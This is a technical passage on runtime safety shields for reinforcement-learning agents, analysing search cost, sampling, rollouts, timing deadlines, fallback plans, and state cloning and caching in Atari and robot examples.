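O(…) means that the number grows no faster than this expression, up to a constant factor. Each additional opponent multiplies the expression by another factor of the same kind.

With a horizon of 15 and three crossings for each snake, the expression is 15 million for snakes of length 10 and about 171 million for snakes of length 15. Yet Könighofer and colleagues found that the longer snakes took only slightly more computing time. The bound appears to be loose because it counts arrangements of the bodies that cannot arise from the current position. The current bodies are known, and each later position follows from the turns the snakes take. If a snake has at most three ways to go at a crossing, three crossings for each snake allow at most 3^6 = 729 combinations of turns. Over 15 steps, that is fewer than 11,000 states, whatever the length of the snakes.

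A longer horizon brings more crossings within reach, and the measured times grew exponentially with it. The shield computes while the snake is still in a corridor, so it must also account for everything the opponent might do before the snake reaches the next crossing. The search therefore covers the length of the corridor plus *h* turns. If every state were a decision state, as in an Atari game in which the player can act on every frame, the search would be larger and the shield would lose the time it has to compute between decisions. Könighofer and colleagues expect that the method would then probably not be applicable.

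### Sampling the outcomes

When an action has thousands of possible outcomes, even a short exhaustive search is impractical. Kearns and colleagues' sparse sampling algorithm instead tries each action *C* times in the simulator, then does the same from each resulting state, down to depth *h*. Working back up, it averages the values of the *C* samples for each action and takes the highest average as the value of the state. With *n* actions, this takes on the order of (nC)^h simulator calls, regardless of the number of states or outcomes.

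With 3 actions, 10,000 outcomes per action and a horizon of 3, an exhaustive search has 2.7 × 10^13 paths. Sampling each action 20 times reduces this to 216,000. On the slippery floor, an action has at most two outcomes, so the shield can try both instead of sampling.

Kearns and colleagues designed the algorithm to maximise reward, and they prove that a suitable *C* and depth bring the result within any chosen error ε of the best possible. For the discounted rewards in their proof, with γ the discount factor and *R*max the largest reward, they choose

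- Vmax = Rmax / (1 − γ), the largest possible total reward
- λ = ε(1 − γ)² / 4
- H = log_γ(λ / Vmax), rounded up
- C = (Vmax² / λ²) × (2H log(kHVmax² / λ²) + log(Rmax / λ))

where *k* is the number of actions. These values are far too large to use directly. With 3 actions, γ = 0.9, a maximum reward of 1 per step and an error of 1 on a scale that goes up to 10, the formulas give a depth of 79 and about 56 billion samples of each action at every node. The theorem establishes that the cost need not depend on the number of states, but a practical shield would have to use much smaller numbers and give up the proven accuracy.

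A shield can use the method by giving a path the value 1 if it stays safe for *h* steps and 0 otherwise. Kearns and colleagues note that their results extend to a fixed horizon without discounting. However, they also reduce the running time to its square root by taking fewer samples at deeper levels, where discounting makes rewards count for less. In a shield, a collision at step *h* counts as much as one at step 1, so that argument does not apply.

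Sampling can also miss rare accidents. With 20 samples, the shield has a 98% chance of missing an outcome that occurs once in 1,000 attempts. Even an outcome with probability 0.02 needs 149 samples for a 95% chance of appearing at least once. With three actions and a horizon of 3, taking 149 samples per action produces (3 × 149)^3, or about 89 million, paths. The algorithm also overestimates safety on average, because it takes the best of several noisy averages and so tends to favour actions whose samples happened to turn out well. More samples reduce this error, but a shield based on sparse sampling can't guarantee that an action is safe under every outcome.

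### Following one fixed policy

Computation stops growing exponentially with the horizon if the shield simulates the proposed action and then follows one fixed policy to the end of the horizon, instead of searching for the best continuation. Repeating this *m* times takes *m* · *h* simulated steps per action. Kearns and colleagues describe a similar effect in related work. When they searched only among policies with smoothly adjustable parameters, each improvement step took time linear in the horizon.

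These rollouts estimate the risk of taking an action and then following that particular policy, whereas a full search finds the lowest risk any policy could achieve after that action. The rollout policy's risk can't be below that minimum, so if the estimate is accurate, a shield that blocks actions whose rollouts are too risky will never allow an action that the full search would reject at the same threshold. It may also block actions that a better policy would have made safe. How much it blocks depends on the policy used. Rollouts of a reckless agent's own policy can make a harmless action look dangerous, because the agent crashes later through choices that the shield would have prevented.

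For the robot that brakes from 2 m/s towards a fixed wall, full braking is the safest continuation. Because this is known in advance, the shield needs only one rollout of 21 steps for each of the three actions, provided the brakes work reliably. These 63 steps give the same answer as the 15.7 billion steps of the exhaustive search. If another vehicle were following closely, full braking might cause a collision that gentler braking would avoid, and a failed rollout would no longer prove that the action was unsafe.

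When outcomes are random, the number of rollouts needed depends on the risk the shield has to detect. If the true risk is at least 0.02, the chance of seeing no violation in 149 rollouts is below 5%. At a horizon of 21, checking three actions with 149 rollouts each takes 9,387 simulated steps, just within the budget of 10,000. Detecting a risk ten times smaller takes about ten times as many rollouts.

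Longer horizons are feasible when computation grows linearly with the horizon. Goodall and Belardinelli say that Giacobbe and Kroening's search has substantial overhead at a horizon of 5, whereas latent shielding rolls out learned policies in a learned model of the environment at a horizon of 15.

In the table, *d* is the largest number of decision states on a path, *C* is the number of samples per action at each node and *m* is the number of rollouts per action. All the guarantees assume that the model or simulator is correct.

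| Method | Worst-case cost of one decision | What the shield learns |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive tree search | about (nb)^h | exact *h*-step safety of each action |
| Search that merges repeated states | at most h × the triples within reach | the same, but the shield must store the states |
| Dynamic programming over all states | h × all triples | exact *h*-step safety in every state |
| Branching only at decision states | at most h · n^d with deterministic outcomes | exact, if the agent keeps to each choice until the next decision state |
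| Sparse sampling | about (nC)^h | an estimate of the lowest achievable risk, which can miss rare outcomes |
| Rollouts of one policy | n · m · h | an estimate of the risk under that policy; in a deterministic system, one safe rollout proves the action *h*-step safe |

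## Are published shields fast enough, and what happens when the answer is late?

In published measurements, a shield that searched at run time answered within a second at horizons up to 17, and shields that looked up stored risks took about a millisecond on average. Neither set of measurements includes a count of late answers, so they don't show that a shield would keep up with an agent that can't wait.

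For the run-time search in the two-player Snake game, Könighofer and colleagues timed 200 shield computations per setting and reported the average and the longest. The settings combined snakes of length 10 or 15 with every horizon from 10 to 29. Each time includes building the small MDP for the next crossing and calculating the risk of each corridor with Storm, a program that checks probabilistic models. The group had published the same timings two years earlier in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020), where they state that all the experiments ran on a laptop processor, an Intel Core i7-4700MQ at 2.4 GHz, with 16 GB of memory.

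Up to a horizon of 17, every computation finished within a second. At a horizon of 20, the average was still below a second, but the longest computation took about 3 s. Near a horizon of 30, the average passed 10 s and the longest computations took minutes.

The longest time roughly tripled as the horizon grew from 17 to 20 steps, a factor of about 1.4 per step. At this rate, a processor ten times faster would add only about six steps to the horizon that fits into a second.

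Könighofer and colleagues base the one-second deadline on the assumption that each task, here the trip along one corridor, takes at least that long. But players can change the speed of the snakes. If the game ran twice as fast, the shield would have half a second, and the longest horizon it could compute in time would drop from 17 to about 15, which they used in their learning experiments. They consider horizons near 30 feasible in a factory, where a robot's task may take minutes.

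They compare their timings with the six hours needed to compute Jansen and colleagues' offline Pac-Man shield, which had a horizon of 10. The comparison is loose because the games differ and the offline computation covered only one opponent at a time, with the shield combining the results for four opponents during play. The six hours also covered every state, whereas each Snake computation covers one decision. If each online computation took a full second, six hours would cover 21,600 decisions. An agent that runs for months in a small, fixed environment may therefore need less computing in total with an offline shield. The trade-off changes at long horizons, where both computations take longer. At 10 s per decision state, a day of online computing covers only 8,640 states, and Könighofer and colleagues estimate that an offline shield with a horizon near 30 would take days to compute.

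### Faster answers from stored risks

In 2026, Heck and colleagues measured much shorter times for shields that do almost all their computation in advance. They first calculated the lowest achievable risk in every state, which took less than a second for each model. At run time, the simplest shields look up the risks of the possible next states and compare the result with a limit. These shields have no lookahead horizon because the stored risks cover an unlimited future.

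The tests used four models with between 15 and about 87,000 states, on one core of a server processor (AMD EPYC 9124). The simplest shields answered between 2,200 and 3,000 queries a second, including simulator time. The slowest design answered between 700 and 1,800. It keeps adding to the set of choices it allows as the agent runs, and it solves a small optimisation problem to check whether a new choice is in that set.

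The speed of the slowest design also depends on how long the agent has been running, because the design takes the agent's earlier choices into account. On one of the drone-delivery models, lengthening each run from 10 to 200 steps cut the rate from 2,200 to 300 queries a second. Even then, an average answer took about 3 ms, far less than the 0.1 s available to the robot that brakes from 2 m/s. But like any offline shield, these designs need a model small enough to solve beforehand.

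A shield can't branch over a list of actions when the controls are continuous, as with a motor whose force can take any value. *Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding (Student Abstract)* (Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that uses a linear model to predict the motion over several steps. At each step, the shield solves a quadratic program to find a sequence of controls that satisfies linear safety limits at every predicted step and whose first action is as close as possible to the agent's proposal. It carries out that first action and then solves a new program. A longer horizon adds variables and limits to the program but doesn't multiply the number of paths. The two-page abstract describes the interventions as real-time and reports tests on simulated legged robots, but it gives no solving times, horizon length or deadline.

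The table therefore contains only the Snake shield and the stored-risk shields. The times for the latter include the simulator.

| Shield | Horizon | Hardware | Mean time | Longest time | Deadline | Did the simulator wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snake, Könighofer and colleagues | 17 | laptop | under 1 s | under 1 s | 1 s, assumed | not reported |
| Snake | 20 | laptop | under 1 s | about 3 s | 1 s, assumed | not reported |
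| Snake | near 30 | laptop | over 10 s | minutes | minutes, assumed for factory tasks | not reported |
| Stored risks, Heck and colleagues | none | one server core | 0.3–0.5 ms | not reported | none | apparently |
| Stored risks with updates, 50-step runs | none | one server core | 0.6–1.4 ms | not reported | none | apparently |
| Stored risks with updates, 200-step runs | none | one server core | 1.1–3.3 ms | not reported | none | apparently |

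### Why an average below the deadline is not enough

At a horizon of 20, the Snake shield's average response time is below its deadline, but its longest is three times the deadline. The average can stay below the deadline even when a few answers are very late. Suppose the braking robot's shield takes 50 ms for 99 decisions out of 100 and 1 s for the other. The average is 59.5 ms, below the 0.1 s deadline. But the robot decides ten times a second, so a slow decision occurs about every 10 s. If the robot keeps moving at 2 m/s while it waits for the answer, it covers 2 metres, which is its stopping distance.

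Searches tend to take longest in states near a violation, so late answers could be rare overall but still common in the situations the shield was added to handle. A designer should record how long the shield takes in those states separately from the overall average.

The longest computation time in a sample is more informative than the average, but other computations can take longer. If 1.5% of all computations took more than a second, a random sample of 200 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. So 200 answers within a second are good evidence that fewer than 1.5% take longer. But if 1.5% of answers were late, a robot that decides ten times a second would still get a late one about every 7 seconds. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one answer in 10,000 is late, the designer would need about 30,000 measurements with no late answers, taken in situations like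 those the robot will meet.

Könighofer and colleagues say that their method does not guarantee a maximum computing time, so the agent may reach a crossing before the shield has finished. They recommend it when the average time between decision states is longer than the average analysis time. This makes late answers less frequent, but the shield can still be late when a slow computation coincides with a short corridor.

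Heck and colleagues report only average times. For their slowest design, the average includes both answering queries and updating the shield. As the agent runs, the shield blocks fewer choices and needs fewer updates, so the average can improve without any single update becoming faster.

### What happens if the simulator waits for the shield?

A typical reinforcement-learning simulator advances only when the program requests the next step, so the simulated robot does not move while the shield computes. In such a simulator, the same shield would prevent as many collisions if it took an hour per decision as it would if it took a millisecond.

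The simulator in Heck and colleagues' tests apparently waited for the shield's answer, since a million shielded actions on the smaller drone model took 377 s with a simple shield and 1,471 s with the slowest one. Waiting was reasonable because the tests were meant to compare how safe and how permissive the shields were. Könighofer and colleagues do not report whether the Snake game waited, so the absence of collisions during training with a horizon of 15 isn't clear evidence that every answer was on time.

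A simulator that waits for the shield is often the right choice for training, since a slow shield then only makes training take longer. But the agent then never experiences what happens after a late answer, such as sudden braking, and may handle it badly once it runs on a real machine.

A designer can test a deadline in simulation by letting the simulated world keep running for as long as the shield takes to compute, with the robot doing whatever it would do without an answer. The designer can then count late answers and the collisions they cause. The test should run on the robot's own computer, or at least use computing times measured there.

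### Computing the next answer during the current action

A shield has more time if it starts computing before the agent needs the answer. The Snake shield starts while its snake is still in a corridor. The opponent may turn several times before the snake reaches the next crossing, so the shield computes the possible states on arrival and their probabilities. It then averages the risk of each corridor at that crossing over these states.

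An average risk can hide a bad case. Suppose the opponent is equally likely to turn left or right before the agent arrives. The agent's first corridor has a risk of 0 if the opponent turns left and 0.2 if it turns right, so its average risk is 0.1. The second corridor has a risk of 0.12 in both cases. The Snake shield allows only the corridor with the lowest average risk, which is the first, but that corridor is the worse choice if the opponent has turned right.

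Könighofer and colleagues reduce this problem by recomputing the risks after the opponent has chosen, if enough time remains. In the example, the new risks are 0.2 and 0.12, so the shield switches to the second corridor. The update can be quick because the probabilities in the model have not changed. The shield only moves the starting point to the observed state, and it can reuse many values from the first computation. A corridor that already has a risk of zero needs no update, because it is safe whatever the opponent does. If an update doesn't finish in time, the shield still has its first answer.

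The braking robot has no corridors, but its shield can compute the next decision while the robot carries out the current action. The search must start from the state the robot will be in when the answer takes effect, because the measured state will be out of date by then.

Suppose the robot is moving at 2 m/s, 2.25 metres from the wall, and the shield takes 0.1 s to check whether the robot can safely hold its speed for another step. Holding speed from the measured position would leave 2.05 metres. The robot needs 2 metres to stop, so the action passes the check. But the robot moves 0.2 metres during the check, so it begins the approved step 2.05 metres from the wall and ends it 1.85 metres away. Even if it then brakes fully, it hits the wall at about 0.55 m/s.

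A correct shield first moves the robot forward by 0.2 metres in the model and then searches. It blocks holding speed because only 1.85 metres would remain, which is too little to stop in. It allows braking, which stops the robot 0.05 metres from the wall. The prediction adds one simulated step to the whole search, with no branching because the robot has already committed to its current action.

If the shield takes *d* seconds, a robot at full speed needs 2.2 + 2*d* metres free at the moment of measurement to be allowed another step at that speed. That is 2.4 metres for a delay of 0.1 s and 4.2 metres for 1 s. A slow shield can therefore be safe, provided its delay is predictable, but it keeps the robot further from the wall.

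If the delay varies, the shield can predict the state at the deadline and hold any early answer until then. An answer ready after 0.03 s still applies to the state at 0.1 s, so the robot should not act on it sooner. When outcomes depend on chance, the current action can lead to several states, and the shield has to search from all of them. It also has to predict where other agents could be. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s can be up to 15 cm from the measured position after 0.1 s. The Snake shield makes this kind of prediction over longer periods when it computes where the opponent could be at the next crossing.

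### What should the agent do until the answer arrives?

A shield should respond differently to a late answer than to a failed check. A failed check means that no action meets the safety requirement, so the shield can only limit the damage. When the answer is late, safe actions may well exist, but the shield hasn't found them yet. Letting the agent's proposed action through would leave the agent unprotected whenever the search is hard.

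Könighofer and colleagues restrict their method to settings where the agent has an alternative, such as waiting. A robot standing in front of a fixed wall can wait as long as necessary. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot pause, as Cserna (2019) points out in *Real-Time Planning for Robots*. A moving robot cannot pause immediately either, because it has to brake first.

A fixed default action, such as full braking, takes no time to choose. It suits the braking robot because every correctly approved action leaves enough room to stop. In traffic, the same default could cause a rear-end collision. A designer relying on a default action has to show that it is safe in every state where the shield's answer might be late, which can be as hard as the shield's original problem.

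The shield can avoid this by reusing its last verified plan. When it approves an action because some continuation is safe, it has already found such a continuation and can store it. Suppose the shield approves another step at 2 m/s because 20 braking steps afterwards would stop the robot before the wall. If the next answer is late, the robot carries out the first braking step. If the answer after that is also late, it carries out the second. When a new answer arrives on time and approves another action, the shield replaces the old plan with the new continuation.

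Any number of late answers is then harmless, because the stored plan ends with the robot stopped in front of a fixed wall. Each late answer only slows the robot by 0.1 m/s. This holds as long as the first plan is in place before the robot sets off and the model is correct. In traffic, the plan would also have to account for what other vehicles might do.

A plan that covers a fixed number of steps can run out if answers keep arriving late. With a horizon of 5, the shield can store four steps after the approved action. If four answers in a row are late, the robot has no verified action left.

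When outcomes depend on chance, a list of actions may not be enough, because the right second action can depend on whether the first one worked. The shield then has to store a policy that covers every outcome. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) describes a shield with such a backup policy. Before each action, the shield simulates the next state and checks whether the backup policy could, with high probability, recover from there. If the check fails, the backup policy takes over. It could also do so when the check is late, if it was verified for the agent's current state.

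That condition matters because a backup policy may behave differently once it has been running for a few steps. The paper defines recoverability for a newly started backup policy, so if the policy is already running, the shield has to check its next step again before relying on it. Even with this check, no shield of this kind can guarantee safety forever, because at every step there is some chance of a disturbance large enough to push the system out of the safe region.

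### Interrupting the search at the deadline

The shield can also stop searching when time runs out and use what it has found. The simplest way is to search to a horizon of 1, then 2, and so on, and use the result from the last search it completed. With 3 actions and a budget of 10,000 simulated steps, the shield reaches a horizon of 8 if it keeps the states from the previous round, or 7 if it starts again each time.

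But with the shorter horizon, the shield misses more dead ends. At a horizon of 8, the braking robot can still hit the wall at 1.3 m/s. This kind of shield becomes more permissive when it is short of time, which may be when the agent is close to danger.

The alternative is to block every action until the search has proved it safe. A proof is a path, or a policy if outcomes vary, that ends in a state where the agent can stay safe for ever. At the deadline, the shield allows only the actions with a proof, and blocks undecided actions along with any the search has ruled out. If no action has a proof, the agent continues with its stored plan. Running out of time therefore makes the shield more restrictive, but the agent remains safe.

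The same principle applies to probabilities. Suppose the search has covered outcomes with a total probability of 0.95 and found them all safe. The risk is then between 0 and 0.05. If the designer accepts a risk of 0.02, the shield can't allow the action yet, but it can once the safe outcomes found total 0.98. Examining the most likely outcomes first therefore saves time.

Planning research distinguishes two kinds of search under time pressure. An anytime search finds a complete plan and then improves it for as long as time allows, but, as Cserna points out, nothing limits the time it takes to find the first plan. A real-time search limits the time for every action. It explores part of the way to the goal, commits to an action, and continues planning while the agent moves. Like a shield with a short horizon, traditional real-time search can miss dead ends.

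Cserna's safe version of real-time search divides the budget between making progress and proving safety. The progress search examines states in order of estimated total cost, which is the cost of reaching the state plus the estimated cost from there to the goal. At intervals, the method pauses this search and tries to prove that the most promising state found so far is safe. It does so by running a second search from that state, trying first the states that seem closest to a known safe state. If the second search succeeds, the agent has a route to the promising state and from there to safety.

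The planner needs part of its budget to find a route to the goal and part to prove that the agent can follow it safely. The best split depends on how hard the proofs are. For the robot in front of a fixed wall, a proof takes at most 20 simulated braking steps, so 100 proofs use at most 2,000 steps of a budget of 10,000. In other environments, proofs can take much longer. Cserna measured how their difficulty varied with altitude in a simulated airspace, and compared the average speed that agents reached with different splits.

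A shield could use the same idea with a simpler division. The agent's policy already chooses how to make progress, so the shield can use nearly all its computation for safety proofs. It would first try to prove that the agent's highest-ranked action is safe, then move to the next if it found no proof within a set number of steps. On a slower computer, the shield would find fewer proofs and interfere more, but it would not allow more dangerous actions.

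The agent can also act to gain computing time. Cserna describes a planner that sometimes chooses an action that leaves it more time to plan the next step over one that leads to the best state it has found. The aim is to reduce the total of planning and travel time, so a 10 s route that takes 2 s to plan is better than a 5 s route that takes 10 s to plan. The braking robot could similarly slow down before a junction where the search is likely to be long. At 1 m/s, it covers half the distance during each computation and needs only 0.5 metres to stop.

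## How do state cloning, caching and pruning reduce the work?

State cloning, caching and pruning cut an ordinary decision to a few simulated steps but leave the worst case almost unchanged. With 18 actions and a horizon of 5, an Atari shield can approve the agent's choice after 5 simulated steps, or after 1 if it reuses results from the previous decision. It may still need about 2 million simulated steps to show that no action is safe.

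### The search in the Atari shield

Giacobbe and Kroening's shield starts by guessing that the agent's own plan is safe, and it looks at alternatives only if the guess turns out to be wrong. At each decision it works as follows:

1. Clone the emulator's current state, which means saving a complete copy to return to.
2. Simulate *h* steps, with the agent's policy choosing every action.
3. If all the states on this path are safe, restore the copy and let the agent act.
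4. If the path reaches an unsafe state, roll the emulator back and try other continuations of the same first action. Skip any path that an earlier search found to be unsafe.
5. If every continuation fails, repeat the search for the action that the agent ranks next, and so on down the ranking.
6. If no action starts a safe path, let the agent take its original choice.
7. Keep the record of unsafe paths for the next decision.

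The paper doesn't specify the order in which the shield tries alternatives in step 4. Changing the latest action first is a natural choice because the shield then has to store only one state for each step of the current path.

Under the formal definition, an action passes if it starts a safe path of *h* steps or if no such path exists. The second condition, which corresponds to step 6, means that every action passes when the agent is in a dead end within the horizon.

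Giacobbe and Kroening repeat the every-trace wording of their introduction in an extended abstract, but their poster matches the formal definition: the shield changes an action only when it "unavoidably leads to unsafe state within n steps". The formal definition measures a path by its states, so a path of length 5 contains only four actions, but the accompanying text describes simulating *H* steps. The counts below use five actions.

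In the grid robot example, the robot is at speed 2 with 5 free cells ahead, the horizon is 3, and the policy always ranks accelerating first, holding second and braking third. The shield first simulates accelerating twice, which ends in a crash. It goes back one step and tries holding speed 3, which also ends in a crash, then braking, which leaves the robot against the wall at speed 2. All three actions crash from there, so the shield rules out accelerating as the first action after 7 simulated steps. It then tries holding first and, after 9 more steps, finds the safe path hold, hold, brake. The search takes 16 steps in total, compared with 39 for the full tree.

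### What does a saved state have to contain?

Most researchers run Atari games through the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), a program built around an emulator. Its save command stores the game's memory, registers and address counters, and its restore command returns the game to that point (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012, *The Arcade Learning Environment*). This is enough for a shield, which only has to go back to states it has already visited. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (Yin, Thiagarajan and colleagues, 2023) calls this local access. It contrasts this with random access, where a program can start the simulator in any state, which is hard to offer because the program may not know which states are possible.

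According to the *Arcade Learning Environment Technical Manual* (Machado, Hausknecht and Bellemare, 2018), ALE can copy its state with cloneState, which leaves out the state of the random-number generator, or with cloneSystemState, which includes it. The manual recommends cloneState for planning.

Whether the shield copies the random-number generator matters because ALE's controls are random by default. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, ALE ignores the agent's choice and repeats the previous action with probability 0.25. If the shield copies the generator, its simulated futures contain the same random repeats that the real game is about to produce. The shield then uses knowledge of the future that it would not have outside a simulator, so it looks safer in tests than it is. If the shield doesn't copy the generator, each simulated path is only one random sample,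 so one safe path is weak evidence that an action is safe.

To get a guarantee, the shield can switch off the repeats in its own copy of the game and check both outcomes of every action. This takes no more simulated steps than the full tree, because the emulator still carries out one of the same 18 actions. But the test is stricter, because every action fails if repeating the previous action would be unsafe. Giacobbe and Kroening avoided this problem because the only randomness in their tests was the number of idle frames at the start of each game.

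Some of the information needed to restore a state lies outside the emulator. For Atari, *OPTS-TTPO* (2026), a training method that restarts agents from saved states, also saves the recent frames that the agent sees together, the buffers that combine consecutive frames, and the counters for lives and elapsed steps. For MuJoCo, a physics simulator, it saves joint positions, velocities, simulation time and the statistics used to scale the agent's observations.

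The effect of an omission depends on what is missing:

- **Part of the physical state.** The robot that brakes from 2 m/s has 2.1 metres free, and its shield saves position but not speed. The shield first simulates braking until the robot stops. It then restores the position, but the speed stays at zero. Holding speed now means standing still, so the shield approves it. In reality, holding leaves 1.9 metres, and the robot needs 2 metres to stop.
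- **The agent's recent frames.** The policy sees images from an abandoned branch and may choose a different action. The shield's verdict on that action is still correct, but the agent may play worse.
- **The safety label's own memory.** In Boxing, Giacobbe and Kroening's label adds up the points lost to the opponent and reports a knockout at 100. If the shield doesn't roll back this total, punches from abandoned branches stay in the count. Eventually, it detects knockouts that never happened and blocks safe actions.

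A real robot can't be reset to an earlier state, so a physical system needs a model. Slides from Imperial College London list the need for an emulator as the drawback of the Atari shield. A video game's simulator is the environment itself, but Yin and colleagues point out that the simulator for a robot arm or a car is a simplified version. The robot's shield therefore has to set up its model from sensor readings before each search. If the sensors report 1.95 m/s when the robot is moving at 2 m/s, the shield underestimates the stopping distance by about 10 cm. The designer has to allow for such errors with a safety margin.

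### What does cloning cost?

Bellemare and colleagues report that ALE emulates up to 6,000 frames a second, but they give no separate figure for saving or restoring a state. Counting these operations still shows when cloning is worthwhile. With 18 actions and a horizon of 5, searching the full tree takes 111,151 saves and 1,889,567 restores. If the shield saved only the current state, it would need just as many restores and would have to replay each path from the beginning, simulating 9.4 million steps instead of 2 million. The additional saves are therefore worthwhile unless each takes longer than simulating about 67 frames.

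The search restores a state nearly as often as it simulates a step. If restoring a state takes as long as simulating a frame, restores almost double the search time.

Measurements from another field show that the slowdown from copying depends on what else the program is doing. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that saves and copies entire software sandboxes so that a language-model agent can search through different ways to complete a task. On nine system-administration tasks, saving full copies had ten times the overhead of saving only the changes. But the full search was only 9% slower with full copies, partly because the system made them while the language model was working. An Atari shield has no language model to wait for while it makes copies, though it also has far less to copy.

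### When can a shield reuse an earlier result?

The set of *k*-step safe states never grows as *k* increases, so a state that passes at one horizon also passes at every shorter one, and a state that fails at one horizon also fails at every longer one.

The shield can store two numbers for each state, the longest horizon that passed and the shortest that failed. If these are 3 and 6, it has to search again only for horizons of 4 and 5.

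Failed safety checks are more useful than passed ones at the next decision. A state *d* steps ahead has to be safe for *h* − *d* steps. After the agent acts, the same state is *d* − 1 steps ahead and has to be safe for *h* − *d* + 1 steps. A state that passed the first check therefore has to be checked one step further, while one that failed is still unsafe, so the Atari shield can remember unsafe paths without checking them again.

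The grid robot benefits from this at its second decision, when it has held its speed and is at speed 2 with 3 free cells. Its policy proposes accelerating, which would leave it at speed 3 against the wall. All three actions crashed from that state in the first search, so the shield rejects accelerating without any simulation. To approve holding, the shield extends the remaining safe path, which takes 3 new steps. Without stored results, the second decision would take 11 steps.

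In a deterministic system, the shield needs to simulate only one new step per decision as long as the agent follows the path that the shield has verified. Suppose that path is *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₕ. After the agent takes the first action and reaches *s*₁, the remaining *h* − 1 steps are already known to be safe. The shield therefore restores the saved copy of *s*ₕ and simulates one more step with the agent's policy. If the new state is safe, the shield again has a safe path of *h* steps and can repeat the process at the next decision.

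At a horizon of 5, a thousand such decisions take 1,004 simulated steps instead of 5,000. At a horizon of 21, they take 1,020 instead of 21,000, so the longer horizon adds only 16 steps while the agent stays out of danger. An agent in training often tries something new, and the shield then has to simulate a new path. If this happens at one decision in ten and the new path is safe at the first attempt, the average at a horizon of 5 is 1.4 simulated steps per decision.

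### How does a shield recognise a state it has seen before?

Planners for Atari games also keep the part of the search tree below the chosen action. Bandres, Bonet and Geffner do this in *Planning with Pixels in (Almost) Real Time* (2018) with a planner that observes only the screen, and they note that different memory states can produce the same screen. A shield that stored its results by screen image could therefore reuse a safe state's result for a dead end that looks identical.

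For games played with a joystick, the 128 bytes of memory are enough to identify a state. For games played with a paddle, *Estimates for the Branching Factors of Atari Games* (2021) also includes the paddle's position. The emulator has registers and timers too, but according to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), the memory and the joystick inputs are enough to infer the next state.

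The shield therefore needn't compare everything it saves. If the comparison leaves out something relevant, the shield treats different states as the same and may err in either direction. Including something irrelevant, such as a count of elapsed frames, adds work but doesn't change the verdicts. A careful design saves everything and compares only what can affect future safety, including any running total that a safety label uses.

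On a physical robot, the measured state rarely matches the predicted one exactly. A stored result then applies only if the shield proved it with a margin that covers the difference.

### Which shortcuts change the verdict?

In a deterministic system, one safe path is enough to prove an action safe. A shortcut that skips some continuations therefore can't admit an unsafe action, though it may miss the only safe path and block a safe action. Shortcuts that skip steps or possible outcomes can admit unsafe actions. The table compares each shortcut with a full search to the same horizon.

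| Shortcut | Same verdict? | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first safe continuation | yes, in a deterministic system | if outcomes vary, admits an unsafe action |
| Try the agent's preferred actions first | yes | none |
| Abandon a path at its first unsafe state | yes | none |
| Merge identical states | yes, if the comparison is complete | either kind |
| Omit continuations that use redundant actions | yes, if they are truly redundant | blocks a safe action |
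| Search to depth 1, then 2, and so on | yes, if the last search finishes | if stopped early, admits an unsafe action |
| Check actions in parallel | yes | none |
| Discard states that show nothing new | no | blocks a safe action |

Abandoning unsafe paths saves the most work when they fail early. If half of the 18 actions are unsafe at every step, abandoning them reduces the largest possible search at a horizon of 5 from 2,000,718 steps to 132,858.

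Merging duplicate states helps in Atari games because many actions have the same effect. In Beam Rider, for example, pressing down does nothing, and neither does the fire button while a bullet is in flight. Bellemare and colleagues' planner simulates all 18 actions from a state, compares the resulting emulator states and keeps one copy of each distinct state. If the 18 actions lead to only 6 different states from every state, the largest search takes 27,990 steps.

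A shield that knows the 6 distinct actions in advance needs at most 9,330 steps, because it doesn't have to simulate the duplicates. ALE provides a list of distinct actions for each game, which the Farama Foundation's *C++ Interface* page calls the minimal action set. If the list leaves out an action that would have saved the agent, the shield may block a safe choice. The shield must still check every first action the agent can choose, unless it knows the action duplicates one already checked.

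Searching to depth 1, then 2, and so on helps with deadlines but doesn't reduce the work. With 18 actions and a horizon of 5, restarting the search at each new depth adds about 6% to the work of the full search.

Parallel computing shortens the wait without reducing the total work. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can check each action separately, so 18 processors could each check one Atari action. Each would then simulate at most 111,151 steps, about as many as a single processor needs for a horizon of 4. Using 18 processors instead of one therefore adds one step to the horizon in about the same time.

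Some planners go further and discard states that a full search would explore. Bandres and colleagues keep a state only if some feature, such as a colour in a certain part of the screen, appears in it for the first time. The number of states they expand therefore grows in proportion to the number of features, not exponentially with depth. Even so, their planner took 0.5 s per decision, while real-time play requires one every 0.25 s.

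Pruning states that show nothing new suits a planner trying to score points, but it is unsuitable for a shield. Stopping and staying in place is one of a robot's safest options, and the search would discard it because it leads to nothing new.

### Why do the savings shrink near danger?

The table gives the number of simulated steps for 18 actions and a horizon of 5. The times are based on one frame per step at 6,000 frames a second and exclude saving and restoring states, labelling frames and running the agent's neural network.

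| Situation | Simulated steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent follows its checked path | 1 | 0.2 ms |
| The agent's choice passes at the first attempt | 5 | 0.8 ms |
| The agent's choice fails on every path at step 2, and the next action passes at once | 24 | 4 ms |
| A pre-shield checks all 18 actions, and each passes at the first attempt | 90 | 15 ms |
| The agent's choice fails on every path at step 5, and the next action passes at once | 111,156 | 18.5 s |
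| All 18 actions fail on every path at step 5 | 2,000,718 | 5.6 minutes |

An Atari game shows 60 frames a second, which leaves 16.7 ms per frame. The four fastest cases fit within that time, and the other two take more than a thousand times that long.

The amount of work depends mainly on how late the unsafe paths fail. An immediate collision takes little work to detect because every branch ends quickly. A dead end near the search limit takes much more because almost the whole tree below the action looks safe. At a horizon of 6, checking a single action that fails only at the last step can take as much work as checking all 18 actions at a horizon of 5.

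Stored results are also scarce when danger first appears. While the simulated path stays safe, the shield simulates only that path and stores nothing about the alternatives. When the newest step of the path fails, the shield has stored only the four earlier steps and may have to simulate nearly 2 million others. If all of them fail, the following decisions need no simulation until the violation occurs, because each failure also holds for the longer horizon. The delay therefore occurs at the first decision where the shield detects the danger, when there may still be time to avoid it.

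Storing the whole tree in advance would save less than 6% of the steps. After the agent acts, the shield could reuse the 111,150 steps below the chosen action, but the new last layer can have 1,889,568 steps.

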